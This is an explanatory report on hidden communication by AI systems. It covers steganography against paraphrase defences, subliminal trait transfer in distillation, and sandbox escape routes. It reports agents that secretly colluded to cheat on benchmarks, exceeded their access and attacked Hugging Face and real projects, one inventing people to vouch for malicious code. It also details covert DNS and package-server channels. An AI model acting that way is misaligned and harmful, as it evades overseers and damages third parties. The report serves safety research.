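A rewriter has to keep whatever makes the text useful, including its facts, figures, reasoning steps and conclusion. It may change the vocabulary, sentence structure, punctuation and layout. For example, "Since 330° is 30° short of a full turn, its sine is −1/2" could become "The sine of 330° equals −1/2, because adding 30° would complete the circle." This keeps the numbers and the inference but little of the original phrasing. In *Hand and Brain*, Krzyzanowski, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) show that rewording a text while preserving its meaning cannot remove information that the meaning carries.

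The rewriter should also be too weak to read the hidden message, since it might otherwise preserve it. Roger and Greenblatt mostly used GPT-3.5-Turbo to reword text from the stronger GPT-4. But a weak rewriter may be unable to write an equally good version of a difficult text, or may not understand the text well enough to know what it can safely change. For instance, telling whether two instructions in a computer program can be swapped can require a deep understanding of the code. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalizing the original model for writing text that is hard to paraphrase, for example by requiring standard examples and a consistent coding style.

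### Measuring what survives

Since models did not yet hide their reasoning naturally, Roger and Greenblatt tested rewording against the best hiding programs they could build, which could call language models for help. Each trial had four steps:

1. A program receives a question and a random string of n bits, and produces an answer with the string hidden in it.
2. GPT-3.5-Turbo rewords the answer.
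3. Another program tries to recover the string from the reworded version.
4. GPT-4 compares the answers from before and after the rewording with a reference answer, to see how much quality each step cost.

The questions were 256 general instructions and 254 maths problems. To estimate capacity, Roger and Greenblatt assumed that a string either survives intact, which happens in a fraction f of trials, or disappears completely. The capacity in bits per answer is then

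C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

For long strings this is roughly f × n. For example, if a 30-bit string survives in 5 percent of answers, C is about 1.2 bits. The formula doesn't count partly recovered strings, so it can underestimate the capacity, although two other estimation methods gave similar results.

Before rewording, some programs hid several bits in an answer without noticeably reducing its quality. After rewording, almost all conveyed fewer than 2 bits per answer, and only those that damaged the answers most exceeded 1 bit. Answers were typically about a thousand characters long, and Roger and Greenblatt express the limit as 3 bits per kilobyte of text.

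That figure depends on favourable conditions. The rewriter saw the original question and kept only what was relevant to answering it, and a separate check penalized answers that looked suspicious. The check was needed because some crude hiding methods survived rewording, though they were easy to notice. One program that avoided suspicious-looking answers still got an average of 2 bits through, with only a small loss of quality.

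After GPT-3.5-Turbo reworded GPT-4's maths solutions, they kept almost all of their quality advantage over GPT-3.5-Turbo's own, so the rewriter was not simply solving the problems again. However, GPT-4 judged quality only by how good the solutions looked, not by whether the final answers were correct. Rewording reduced performance on general instructions by 8 percent. At 2023 prices, it added about 5 percent to the cost of using GPT-4, and it added about 50 percent to the waiting time.

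The 3-bit figure is an average measured against particular programs, and a future model could get more or fewer bits past the rewriter. Roger and Greenblatt's programs had advantages that a model might lack, such as settings shared in advance between sender and receiver. But a model with long training might discover irregularities of language that no human programmer would think of. The strongest model might also become so much more capable than the strongest trustworthy rewriter that rewording ruins the model's work.

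### How much 3 bits per kilobyte allows

At this rate, 10 kilobytes of text, or roughly 1,700 words, could carry about 30 bits, enough to identify one item out of a billion. Sending a six-digit code would take about 7 kilobytes.

Text that has not been reworded has much more room for hidden messages. Roger and Greenblatt calculated that the answers of Llama 2, an open model, to the general instructions contained an average of 783 bits of random choice in 1,274 characters, or more than 600 bits per kilobyte. Some of that choice affects the meaning, so a rewriter could not remove all of it.

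Whether 3 bits per kilobyte is too many depends on what the message is for. Roger and Greenblatt concluded that the limit would make encoded reasoning mostly useless, because a model needs its intermediate results while it is still working, and a system can reword each part of the reasoning before the model writes the next. A model leaking a secret to the outside can take longer, and it may only need to send a short password. Averages are also less reassuring for secrets, since in the example with a capacity of 1.2 bits, one answer in twenty delivers the whole 30-bit string.

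### The scratchpad test

In 2025 Roger tested whether a real reasoning model depended on encoded reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reworded 10,000 scratchpads (the working a reasoning model writes before its answer) in which an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved maths problems correctly. Roger then trained one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model on the original scratchpads and another on the reworded ones. If the original wording had carried information the model needed, the copy trained on reworded scratchpads should have been worse at maths.

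Rewording the scratchpad while the model is still writing it can distract the model with unfamiliar text, though it may seem a more direct test. In an exploratory trial, asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks lowered its accuracy by 7 percent, even with no rewording.

The two copies were about equally accurate on MATH, a set of competition problems. Rewording the scratchpads in separate pieces gave slightly worse results. Smaller base models scored much lower, but which version they learned from also made little difference. Models trained with an empty scratchpad, or trained to count from 1 to 3,000 instead of reasoning, did poorly, so the scratchpads were necessary. The rewriter sometimes changed the meaning. In one published sample, it inserted "This is wrong" where the original had only proposed to double-check a correct calculation.

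Encoded reasoning therefore seems to have played no significant part in this model's mathematical ability. The test covered only maths, in one early version of one model. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) adds that either result of such a test is hard to interpret. Two copies might perform equally well because the rewording left the code intact, or because the base model failed to learn the code from the original scratchpads. They might also differ for reasons unrelated to a code, since a rewriter can delete a legitimate step or produce text that is harder to learn from.

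### Newer tests of encoded reasoning

Anthropic was the only leading developer to have published such tests when that paper appeared in February 2026. Its April 2026 risk report described a newer test, on Claude Mythos Preview. As before, replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase did not reduce its ability to solve maths problems.

Anthropic concludes from this only that if a model's reasoning text doesn't visibly discuss a topic, the model probably isn't using the text to reason about that topic step by step. It has little confidence that any leading model's reasoning text fully describes how the model reasons. Mythos Preview can also benefit slightly from meaningless filler such as "1 2 3", which gives it more opportunities to compute but carries no message for a rewriter to remove. A technical error also exposed the model's reasoning to the reward system in 8 percent of its reinforcement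 learning episodes. This may have influenced what the model wrote, but Anthropic does not know whether it had a significant effect.

Other researchers have tested whether models can hide their reasoning when asked to. *All Code, No Thought* (Guo, Sleight and Roger, 2026) found that the models it tested struggled to reason in ciphered text. In *NEST* (2026), leading models became much less accurate when they tried to conceal their reasoning, and they answered correctly while successfully concealing it at most 11 percent of the time. Both papers tested models from early 2026 or before, so their results are weak evidence about what later or specially trained models could do.

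*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation* proposes a measure that doesn't require training new copies. It compares how much a piece of reasoning helps the model that wrote it with how much it helps a trusted reader:

gap = (writer's gain − reader's gain) / writer's gain

A gain is the increase in accuracy on some question from seeing the text. In one experiment, the text raised the writer's accuracy by 52 percentage points and the reader's by 37, so the gap was (52 − 37) / 52, or 0.29. A gap of 0 means the reader can use the text as well as the writer can, and a gap of 1 means the text doesn't help the reader at all. The gap depends on the question, because a text might openly reveal the answer to a maths problem while hiding something else.

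The measure can also guide rewording. The researchers trained a small model to reword coded reasoning so that the gap shrank but the writer could still use the text. The model nearly eliminated the gap by making the hidden message readable to the overseer, whereas ordinary rewording tries to destroy the message.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Text can also carry information that no model deliberately put there. Developers often train one model, the student, on text from another, the teacher, a practice called distillation. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student can acquire a teacher's preferences from text unrelated to those preferences, which they called subliminal learning.

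In the basic experiment, a prompt tells the teacher that it loves owls. The teacher then continues lists of random numbers, and a filter discards any output containing anything but numbers. A student that starts from the same model trains on the remaining numbers without seeing the prompt. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that students trained this way chose owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Cloud and colleagues also observed transfer through code and mathematical reasoning. Teachers with broadly harmful tendencies passed these on through numbers too, even after a filter removed numbers with negative associations.

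In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and Fan (2026) attribute the transfer to many small influences. The teacher's bias makes some outputs slightly more likely than others. If the student can pick up these differences, each round of training moves it a little further toward the bias, until its behaviour changes.

Looking at the data may reveal almost nothing about a teacher model's bias, but that bias can still have a large effect on a student model trained on the data. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell a biased teacher's numbers from an unbiased teacher's. Its AUC was 0.53, where 0.50 is chance. With Qwen2.5-7B, students named Donald Trump as their favourite politician in about 0.06 percent of answers after training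 on unbiased numbers, and in about 78 percent after training on numbers from a teacher with that preference.

Narrowing the interface by restricting teachers to one-digit numbers did not help either. These numbers carry at most 3.3 bits each, compared with about 10 bits for numbers up to 999. The team expected less transfer, but it generally became stronger. The capacity of each number is a poor predictor of transfer here because a student sees 10,000 examples, and a preference for one animal takes only a few bits to specify.

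### When the transfer occurs

Some models are much more susceptible than others. In van der Weijden and colleagues' tests, the effect was strong in Qwen, weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. It was also weaker when teachers wrote chess moves instead of numbers. For a few animals, including dogs and tigers, Qwen students became less likely to name the teacher's favourite.

The training method matters just as much. Developers often leave a model's weights fixed and train a small add-on called a LoRA adapter, whose rank limits how many independent ways it can change the model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer peaked at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, corrected part of this by adjusting the learning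 rate separately for each rank, after which transfer declined steadily as rank rose. When trained on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a student with all its weights trained. Training all the weights can also transfer the preference, but it takes far more data.

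Even a strong effect can depend on the prompt. Nief and colleagues trained student models on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. At one rank, 97.9 percent of the students' answers mentioned wolves under that prompt, but only 0.9 percent did under the standard Qwen prompt. A test that uses a different prompt from the one used in training could therefore miss the preference.

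Cloud and colleagues concluded that transfer requires the teacher and student to share a base model, but Feng and colleagues found weak transfer through numbers between different base models. Transfer between unrelated models is easier in a variant called phantom transfer, in which the teacher answers ordinary questions and a filter removes every reference to its preference. Feng and colleagues' results support the explanation that these answers still contain faint, readable traces of the preference. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, looked for these traces by comparing the answers with unbiased ones. Their method scored 0.83 at identifying the topic of the bias when they knew which model was the teacher and 0.46 when they did not, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

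### What filtering and rewording did

*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) tested whether a student could learn maths from a stronger teacher without acquiring its favourite animal. The teacher was a Qwen model and the student a Llama model. The training data combined chat answers with solutions to olympiad problems. The team removed every answer that contained the animal's name or any of 20 related words, along with any that an AI judge flagged. After training on what remained, students still expressed the teacher's preference 34 percent of the time. The team then had the original Llama model reword the data in different ways.

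| Text reworded before training | Stated preference (%) | Maths accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 77 |
| Questions only | 22 | 78 |
| Answers, in pieces | 11 | 73 |
| Answers, as a whole | 5 | 53 |

Rewording whole answers nearly eliminated the preference but also removed much of what the student should have learned. The rewriter often shortened long solutions, and it probably replaced some of the teacher's useful ways of reasoning with its own. Rewording the questions didn't reduce accuracy, but it removed less of the preference, both because it left the teacher's answers intact. An animal preference is also a simple stand-in for a harmful goal, and part of the effect may be that the student produces the animal's name more readily, rather than that it prefers the animal.

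Which model does the rewording also matters. Gisler and colleagues had the biased model, GPT-4.1 nano, paraphrase sentences about unrelated subjects, such as software updates and microscopes, and trained a student from the same model on the results. An AI judge discarded any paraphrase that did not closely preserve the meaning, and a second judge disagreed with only about 2 percent of the first judge's acceptances. The student's preference for dolphins was still 19.1 percentage points higher than that of a student trained on an unbiased model's paraphrases. The preference for eagles was 11.1 points higher, while the effects for elephants and wolves were under 3 points and the effect for owls was not statistically significant.

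The preference transferred almost as well when the dolphin-loving model paraphrased hostile statements, such as one calling dolphins vicious bullies. The student's preference for dolphins then rose by 18.1 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports transfer through paraphrases in Llama-3.1-8B, with a preference for tigers. A rewriter can therefore remove one model's hidden signals and add its own. This is a particular danger when developers train a new model on text that a related model has reworded.

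### Changing the training method

Some defences leave the text as it is and change how the student learns from it. Prasanna and colleagues trained students on 1,000 examples 16 times each instead of 16,000 examples once. The animal preference fell from 34 to 2 percent, with no loss in maths performance. They suggest that repetition leads the student to memorize particular wordings and miss the faint pattern across many examples. This fits Feng and colleagues' finding that more distinct examples strengthen the transfer, but nobody has shown that the defence works for more complex traits.

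Feng and colleagues found that penalizing large changes from a student's original weights made it acquire the preference more strongly. Liu, Dong and Fan instead limited only the changes associated with a particular trait, which reduced the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55 to 6.45 percent with little loss of performance on the main task. Their method requires developers to know which trait to look for. Inoculation prompting has the same requirement, because developers ask the student to show the unwanted trait during training and drop the request afterwards. Prasanna and colleagues found that inoculation prompting worked better when the request identified the animal more specifically.

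### Using the transfer to expose a model

Prasanna and colleagues also tried to use subliminal learning for oversight. They started with 14 versions of a Llama model. Other researchers had given these models secret habits, such as a subtle bias toward Russia's interests, and trained them to deny having them. Prasanna and colleagues then used the models as teachers, training student models on their answers to ordinary chat requests. Under the most direct questioning, the teachers admitted their habits 22 percent of the time on average, while the students averaged 65 percent at the point in training when their rate was highest.

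In a separate run, the team removed every training example in which a judge could see the habit. This again made little difference to how often the students reported the habit. One habit, growing steadily more cheerful over a conversation, could not appear in the data because every example was a single exchange, yet students still described it more than 80 percent of the time.

Sharing a base model again mattered. Smaller Llama students with a different base from the teachers confessed only 18 percent of the time, less often than the teachers did. To use the method on a leading model, an overseer would therefore probably need an earlier version of the same model, which might already be able to conceal its habits.

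## Running tools inside a sandbox

Rewording can remove a hidden message only from text that passes through the rewriter, but an agent that runs code can also send information through files, network requests and other programs. Developers therefore usually run this code in a sandbox, a restricted environment with limited access to the rest of the machine and to the network. In 2026 security researchers reported ways out of several commercial sandboxes, and AI agents in cybersecurity tests attacked real organisations. Designers had intentionally left open most of the routes that the researchers and agents used.

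### What a sandbox restricts

Suppose a user gives a chatbot a spreadsheet and asks for the average of one column. The model writes a short program, and a tool called a code interpreter runs it. The program needs the spreadsheet and little else, so a sandbox can restrict the rest:

- *Files.* The program can read the spreadsheet and save its results, but it can't open other customers' files.
- *Processes.* The program can't control software outside the sandbox. Some services run it in a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system.
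- *Network.* The program can't contact other computers, or can contact only a few.

If every network route were closed, a planted instruction that took over the program would have nowhere to send the data. But Lampson thought total isolation quite impractical in 1973, and it is no easier for AI agents. Useful sandboxes keep some routes open:

- *Approved services.* An agent may need to read and write files in a customer's online storage.
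- *Package servers.* Programmers build on packages of code that other people publish. In the tests described below, OpenAI (2026) let agents install packages only through a server inside the company, which fetched them from public collections and kept copies.
- *Name lookups.* Computers contact each other by numerical address, and the domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.com into addresses. A program usually needs this system to find even one approved service.
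- *Shared files.* A coding agent is useful because it changes files that the developer's other programs will read.

Each of these routes can carry more information than its designers intended. By choosing which of 1,024 packages to request, for example, an agent can send 10 bits to anyone who sees the request. A route's safety also depends on the program at the other end. A package server and a developer's code editor both run outside the sandbox, so the designers have to trust them to safely handle anything the agent might send.

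### Name lookups left open in code interpreters

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a cloud service for building agents, includes a code interpreter with several network settings. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, originally advertised the "sandbox" setting as "complete isolation with no external access". In September 2025 the security firm BeyondTrust (2026) told AWS that code in this setting could still look up domain names on the public internet.

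A DNS lookup can carry a message because the request may reach a server that the name's owner controls, where the owner can read data contained in the name. The reply can carry data back. BeyondTrust used lookups as a covert channel to copy files out of a test account and send commands to the interpreter, even though the sandbox blocked direct connections as promised.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the same leak separately and worked out its cause. The interpreter has to reach S3, Amazon's file storage service, which it finds by name. It needed to look up only S3's names, but the sandbox let it look up any name.

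AWS took more than seven months to close the leak. According to BeyondTrust's timeline, AWS reproduced the problem within days and deployed a fix on 1 November 2025, but had withdrawn it by 17 November because of unspecified "other factors". In December AWS decided to change its documentation instead. The new wording was "limited external network access". AWS said that the service was operating as expected and that customers who wanted complete isolation should use VPC mode, in which they control the network. BeyondTrust published its findings in March 2026, and AWS closed the leak on 15 April.

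The fault lay in how AWS had configured the sandbox and in a description that didn't match, though AWS was right that no software had malfunctioned. Customers relied on that description when they made other decisions. Unit 42 says that people who trust the sandbox often give the interpreter powerful permissions that they would never give to one with internet access. BeyondTrust found that the default permissions in AWS's starter toolkit let an interpreter read every stored file and every saved password or key in the account. An attacker would need to get code into the interpreter, but an instruction planted in an uploaded spreadsheet might be enough to do that.

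Sonrai Security's *Global S3* reports that, since the fix, the interpreter can look up only storage addresses but can use anyone's storage, including an attacker's. Code in the sandbox could therefore still send data out and receive instructions. Sonrai Security does not call this a vulnerability, because AWS documents storage access as a feature. AWS can't know which storage a customer's code will need, and adding limits now could break legitimate work. Like the bill in Lampson's example, storage is a legitimate channel that can carry other information. Customers who want to restrict it have to use VPC mode and list the storage they permit.

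OpenAI had made a similar assumption about ChatGPT. *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (Check Point Research, 2026) reports that OpenAI described ChatGPT's code environment as unable to make direct outbound network requests. Data could leave through approved connections to other services, but only after ChatGPT showed the user what it would send and where. The environment blocked ordinary connections but still allowed domain name lookups.

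The leak also bypassed the approval step. The model operated as if its code environment couldn't send data out, so it didn't treat the leak as a transfer that needed the user's consent. In Check Point Research's demonstration, a customised version of ChatGPT acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results and asked whether the data had been sent anywhere. ChatGPT answered that it had not, while the researchers' server was receiving the patient's name and the medical assessment. A model's account of where data went is weak evidence if the model has no information about the route.

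OpenAI told Check Point Research that it had already found the underlying problem, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone used the leak maliciously. This is only partly reassuring, because the leak produced no warning and users would have had little reason to report anything. In both products, people found the open route by looking for it rather than by noticing an attack.

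### Trusted programs that act on an agent's files

Coding agents often run on a developer's own computer, next to passwords and unpublished code. A common sandbox rule lets the agent change anything in the project folder and protects everything outside it. Researchers at the security firm Pillar spent several months testing four such products: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven ways to escape the sandboxes. In almost every case, the agent could get out without breaking the sandbox itself, by writing something that a trusted program outside would later run, load or treat as safe.

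For example, Cursor's Python extension runs outside the sandbox. It runs a file from the project folder to find which version of Python the project uses. The agent was allowed to change that file, so it could choose what code ran outside the sandbox.

| Product | What was open to the agent | What the designers had assumed | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | The project's copy of Python | The agent's changes stay inside the sandbox | Fixed |
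| Cursor | Settings for Git, a program that tracks changes to code | Git's settings are always in a folder called .git | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Settings that start commands automatically | A settings file can't act outside the sandbox | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | A list of tasks for the code editor | A task list can't act outside the sandbox | Accepted as valid, but with a lower severity |
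| Codex | A Git command on a list of safe commands | The command is safe whatever options it has | Fixed in version 0.95.0, with a reward for a high-severity bug |
| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Docker, a local service with wide access to the computer | Restricting the agent also restricts what Docker does for it | Fixed |
| Antigravity | Features of macOS missing from a list of forbidden operations | The list was complete | Accepted as valid, but with a lower severity |

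The first four rows fit the pattern most closely, because a program outside the sandbox acted on a settings file that the agent had permission to write. Settings files contain instructions for other software, and developers have long used them to automate their work, but the rule about the project folder treated them as ordinary data.

The last three rows concern other gaps. The Codex case shows a limit of rules applied to each tool call, like those in FIDES. A rule that names a command but ignores its options can approve a call that does far more than the rule's author expected. The macOS case comes from a sandbox that allowed everything except listed operations, so one omission was enough to leave a gap. Lampson's doubt about finding every channel in a complex system applies to such a list.

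All seven were newly found weaknesses in the products, and even a customer who had set everything up correctly would have been exposed. Pillar's researchers found them by testing, and Cohen and colleagues don't report any attacks on real users. Google lowered the severity of the two Antigravity reports because an attacker would first have to persuade a developer to trust a project containing planted instructions. That makes an attack harder, but developers routinely open other people's projects. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* notes that the instructions could be in a project's introductory page, a bug report or a package the project uses. Cohen and colleagues don't list a fix for either Antigravity report.

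Pillar recommends running helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent, and recording whether a person, a downloaded project or an agent created each file. This record would work like a FIDES label that stays with the file when another program reads it. Pillar sells software that monitors these handoffs, so it has a commercial interest in the diagnosis, but the vendors' fixes support most of the individual findings.

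### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents escaped a sandbox without any attacker directing them. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. The research model did most of what followed. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity so that it could measure the models' full abilities.

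The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach Artifactory, JFrog's package server, which OpenAI ran on its own network. The server could fetch packages from the internet, so it needed network access that the agents lacked. OpenAI chose this arrangement to reduce the agents' contact with outside networks. It later wrote in a technical report that its controls balanced security and usefulness based on the threats it understood at the time.

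The agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and used them to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into its systems, ran their own code in 41 worker processes on its production servers, and downloaded four private collections of source code. They used passwords and access keys that other people had accidentally left public, and weaknesses in Hugging Face's own software. They gained some of this access by uploading dataset files that Hugging Face's servers then processed, so again a trusted program acted on files that an agent had written.

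OpenAI's report makes it possible to separate the configuration errors from the software flaws.

| When agents first used it (2026) | What it gave them | Kind of weakness | How OpenAI learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | A place to leave files for other agents | Configuration: all agents shared a login that let them write to the server | A team noticed messages around 26 May |
| 26 May | Internet access through the server | Software flaw | The same team noticed forbidden internet access |
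| 26 June | Administrator control of the server | New software flaw | Investigation of an outage on 4 July |
| 8 July | Internet access through the rebuilt server | New software flaw | Investigation after an alert on 19 July |
| 13 July | Administrator control of the rebuilt server | New software flaw | Investigation after the alert on 19 July |
| 19 July | Control of the machine running the server | Publicly known Linux flaw that was still present | Investigation after the alert that day |

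OpenAI could have fixed the shared login and the known Linux flaw. Although it couldn't have patched flaws that nobody had found yet, it could have limited what a compromised package server could reach. OpenAI reported the new flaws to JFrog, and Fortune (2026) reports that JFrog confirmed a fix for the one that gave the agents internet access.

Like the package server, a second permitted route allowed more than its purpose required. OpenAI let agents in some training tasks read internet content through a separate cache with central controls, but agents could also use the cache to send material out. On 26 May, they used it with access keys they had found in public to create content on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this earlier activity was connected to the break-in that Hugging Face later disclosed.

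### The messages that agents left one another

A sandbox that separates an agent from the outside world doesn't necessarily separate it from other agents. OpenAI's agents worked on their own tasks in separate sandboxes, but the sandboxes all used the same package server, so one agent could read what another had written there.

On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note on the package server asking for it. The next day other agents began to find such notes, and the server gradually became a message board. The agents didn't exploit a software flaw at this stage, since OpenAI had given them all the server's login for installing packages.

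Noninterference between the agents had failed. This also undermined the tests, which were supposed to measure what a model could do by itself on each task.

OpenAI rebuilt the server in early July, removed the shared login from new tasks and restricted the requests that agents could make. Two days after the rebuilt server came online, agents were exchanging messages again, this time in folder names rather than inside files. Anyone checking only the contents of files would have missed these messages. The agents later developed conventions for sorting messages, addressing particular agents and sharing tools.

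Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July to help each other cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that the investigators, two from METR, an evaluation group, and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. The messages had first become public earlier in August, when two OpenAI employees described them at the Black Hat security conference. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenAI models behind 'unprecedented cybersecurity incident' teamed up*, citing Bloomberg's account of the talk, reports that agents had spent months leaving notes for each other.

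OpenAI's analysis suggests that impossible tasks were an important cause. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model has ever solved make up 22 percent of all 898 tasks, but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the board. Agents that worked longer were also more likely to take part. The first notes had arisen similarly, from training tasks that required files the agents couldn't get.

Training probably made the behaviour more common. OpenAI teaches its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes they generalised from this to improvised channels. Training also rewarded agents when they succeeded with help from such a channel. In one training run for the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly steady, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that other agents weren't supposed to have, rose sharply. The concept networks described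 earlier learned to leak under a similar incentive, although OpenAI's agents, which are language models, communicated in readable text and not in a private code.

### Alerts that didn't stop the agents

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack from start to finish, and that it had used its own AI to detect and analyse the attack. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

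On 19 July OpenAI's security software raised an alert about unusual use of access rights connected to the package server. Investigators stopped the ExploitGym tests that day. On 20 July they found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the files that the agents had saved on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, which helped show that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

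There had been earlier warnings besides the messages that one team saw in May. Staff who responded to an alert on 27 June traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the package server as a message board and as a way into the network. They advised that there was no need to stop the test. After the outage on 4 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the server, but OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance.

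OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from this research environment, required virtual machines for risky code, and added a second layer of network restrictions outside the sandbox, so that one layer should still work if the other fails. It also monitors models' written reasoning more widely, and says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate in hindsight, for an incident it already knew about, and the alert in June shows that a warning helps only if someone acts on it.

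The agents ran without the filters and instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. In preliminary experiments, adding the product instructions reduced the agents' tendency to attack systems outside the task by more than 99 percent. This is an average measured on particular models and provides no guarantee about the sandbox itself.

### Open internet access at the UK AI Security Institute

Later in July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident that is easy to confuse with OpenAI's. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that no agent escaped from its sandbox, because the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026), however, describes the incident as agents breaking out of a safety test.

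AISI was testing seven models on two simulated computer networks, where agents had to complete challenges such as finding a protected piece of data. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's own systems, and this part of the sandbox worked. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters.

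In 10 of 122 runs, agents took actions against real people or organisations that went beyond the test. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in a sandbox, which limited the damage. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

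These figures are a poor guide to how often a model would behave this way. Mythos 5 took part in 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 35, but a single agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort. The runs also weren't independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used what it had left. OpenAI's agents had communicated through a shared server inside the company, and AISI's did so through a public website. In both tests, each agent was isolated but could still reach places that other agents could reach too.

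AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and it acknowledges that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It hadn't expected agents to direct their actions at real people and hadn't told them not to. Willison (2026) was surprised that AISI used no network restrictions at all, and thought attacks on real targets were entirely unsurprising when the filters were off too.

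The open network was a deliberate choice, and the institute's report doesn't describe any software flaw that let the agents out. Some runs also had a configuration error, in which mistakes in the task instructions led agents to believe that they couldn't solve the challenge within its intended scope. This may have encouraged them to go out of bounds, as the unsolved ExploitGym tasks seem to have done at OpenAI. It can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had the information they needed.

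AISI discovered the problem on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. By then some of the activity was three days old, and AISI had no test-specific monitoring of the agents as they worked. It is now adding such monitoring, along with the kind of detailed network restrictions it already used in its other evaluations. Staff will have to justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default.
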